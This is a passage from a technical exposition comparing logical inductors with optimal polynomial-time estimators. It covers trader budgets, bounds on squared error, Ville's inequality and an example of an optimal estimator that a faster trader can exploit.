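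Averaging an estimator's error over a distribution of questions removes this difficulty, because luck on a particular list doesn't count. But the guarantee doesn't cover a list that someone has chosen. An optimal estimator could be wrong about one k-digit number for each k, and anyone who traded at the estimator's prices on exactly those numbers would lose all their money.

How quickly the deductive process settles sentences also matters. A trader who has bought 1,000 unsettled shares at 50 cents each stands to lose up to $500 if all the sentences could still be false together. A trader with limited losses can therefore bet only as fast as the process settles its bets. The process also gives the market theorems to learn from, which provide much of what advice or a sampler provides for an optimal estimator. But the theorems arrive in the order they are proved, and they may not resemble the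 questions still open.

The conversion also leaves out many traders. A trader who sees φ and "not φ" on sale for a total of 84 cents can buy both without any opinion about φ, so no single rival estimate of φ corresponds to that trade. Each trader can contribute a small piece of logical knowledge without predicting anything, which Garrabrant and colleagues regard as one of the main differences from methods that combine the predictions of experts.

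### What a budget corresponds to

The criterion sets no numerical limit on a trader's gains, but the 2016 algorithm limits the gains of trader k with budget b to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. By the identity, a rival's lead in total squared error is at most twice that, as long as the corresponding trader never loses more than b dollars. For the tenth trader on the list and a budget of $1, the lead is at most 12,288, which averages at most 0.012 per day over a million days and 0.000012 per day over a billion.

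For large, obvious errors the bound can be far better, because a trader can reinvest its winnings. Return to the truths that cost 50 cents on days 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the tenth trader buys one share each time, its limit of $6,144 allows 12,288 such days. If it starts with $1 and always spends everything it has, its money doubles each time. After m of these days it has gained 2^m − 1 dollars, so the limit allows only 12. For the hundredth trader, the number is 102. (This counts only days after the trader has started, and the requirement of continuity changes the numbers slightly.)

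A trader's starting weight therefore works like a prior probability. The number of large errors grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the weight, just as the reflective predictor's total error grows with the length of a rule in bits. But the 2016 algorithm halves the weight at each position on the list. If the list is ordered by length, a 20-bit program may be at position two million, which would allow about two million large errors. If the weight at position k shrank like 1/k² instead, the total weight would still be finite, and the number of large errors allowed would be about 45.

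### From squared errors to a trader's gains

The opposite conversion naturally starts from the ♯ form of optimality, because that form already describes a bet. Suppose that on day n someone draws a question of size n at random and the estimator's output becomes the price. An efficient trader buys or sells at most one share, and the answer comes out before the next day.

The trader's one advantage over an ordinary test is access to the answers to earlier questions. If tests may receive polynomially long advice, the advice can contain those questions and answers. The test then runs the same program for every possible history, and only the advice changes, so the trader's expected gain on day n is at most ε(n), with the same function ε for all histories.

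If ε is negligible, it eventually falls below 1/n², so the values of ε(n) have a finite sum C. Ville's inequality, a standard result about betting games, then implies that a trader who never loses more than b dollars has a probability of at most

(b + C)/(b + M)

of ever being M dollars ahead. For b = 1, C = 1.64 and M = 1,000, this is about 0.26%. As M increases the probability tends to zero, so with probability 1 the trader doesn't exploit these prices.

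This argument requires the errors to have a finite sum, which is a stronger condition than tending to zero. Errors of order 1/n are too large because their sum grows without bound. Over a million days, they can add up to about 14 dollars of expected gains.

Even with negligible errors, the result covers only random questions with prompt answers and traders who deal in one question at a time, so it doesn't make the estimator a logical inductor. It resembles an older idea of Jack Lutz, who used betting strategies to define when a fixed infinite sequence looks, to a polynomial-time observer, like a random draw from a given distribution. Kosoy and Appel consider Lutz's work closely related to their own theory but leave a formal comparison to future work. They also cite Zheng's study of prediction markets in which the traders are polynomial-size circuits, which only connects these markets with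 a computational form of entropy.

The estimators that exist for every problem don't satisfy the condition on errors. Suppose again that a question of size j takes 2^j steps to answer and that a shorter calculation gives no information. Suppose also that the question on day k has size 1.5 log₂ k, so it takes k^1.5 steps to answer. The estimator has only k steps, so its estimate is ½. A trader with k² steps can compute the answer and gain 50 cents. On day 2^20, for example, the question has 30 bits and takes about a billion steps to answer, while the estimator has about a million steps and the trader about a trillion.

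The estimator still counts as optimal under the special fall space, because for any fixed size j it catches up once k reaches 2^j. But the questions grow before it catches up, so the trader gains 50 cents every day. A market has to run for longer than any such trader to resist them all, as a logical inductor does.
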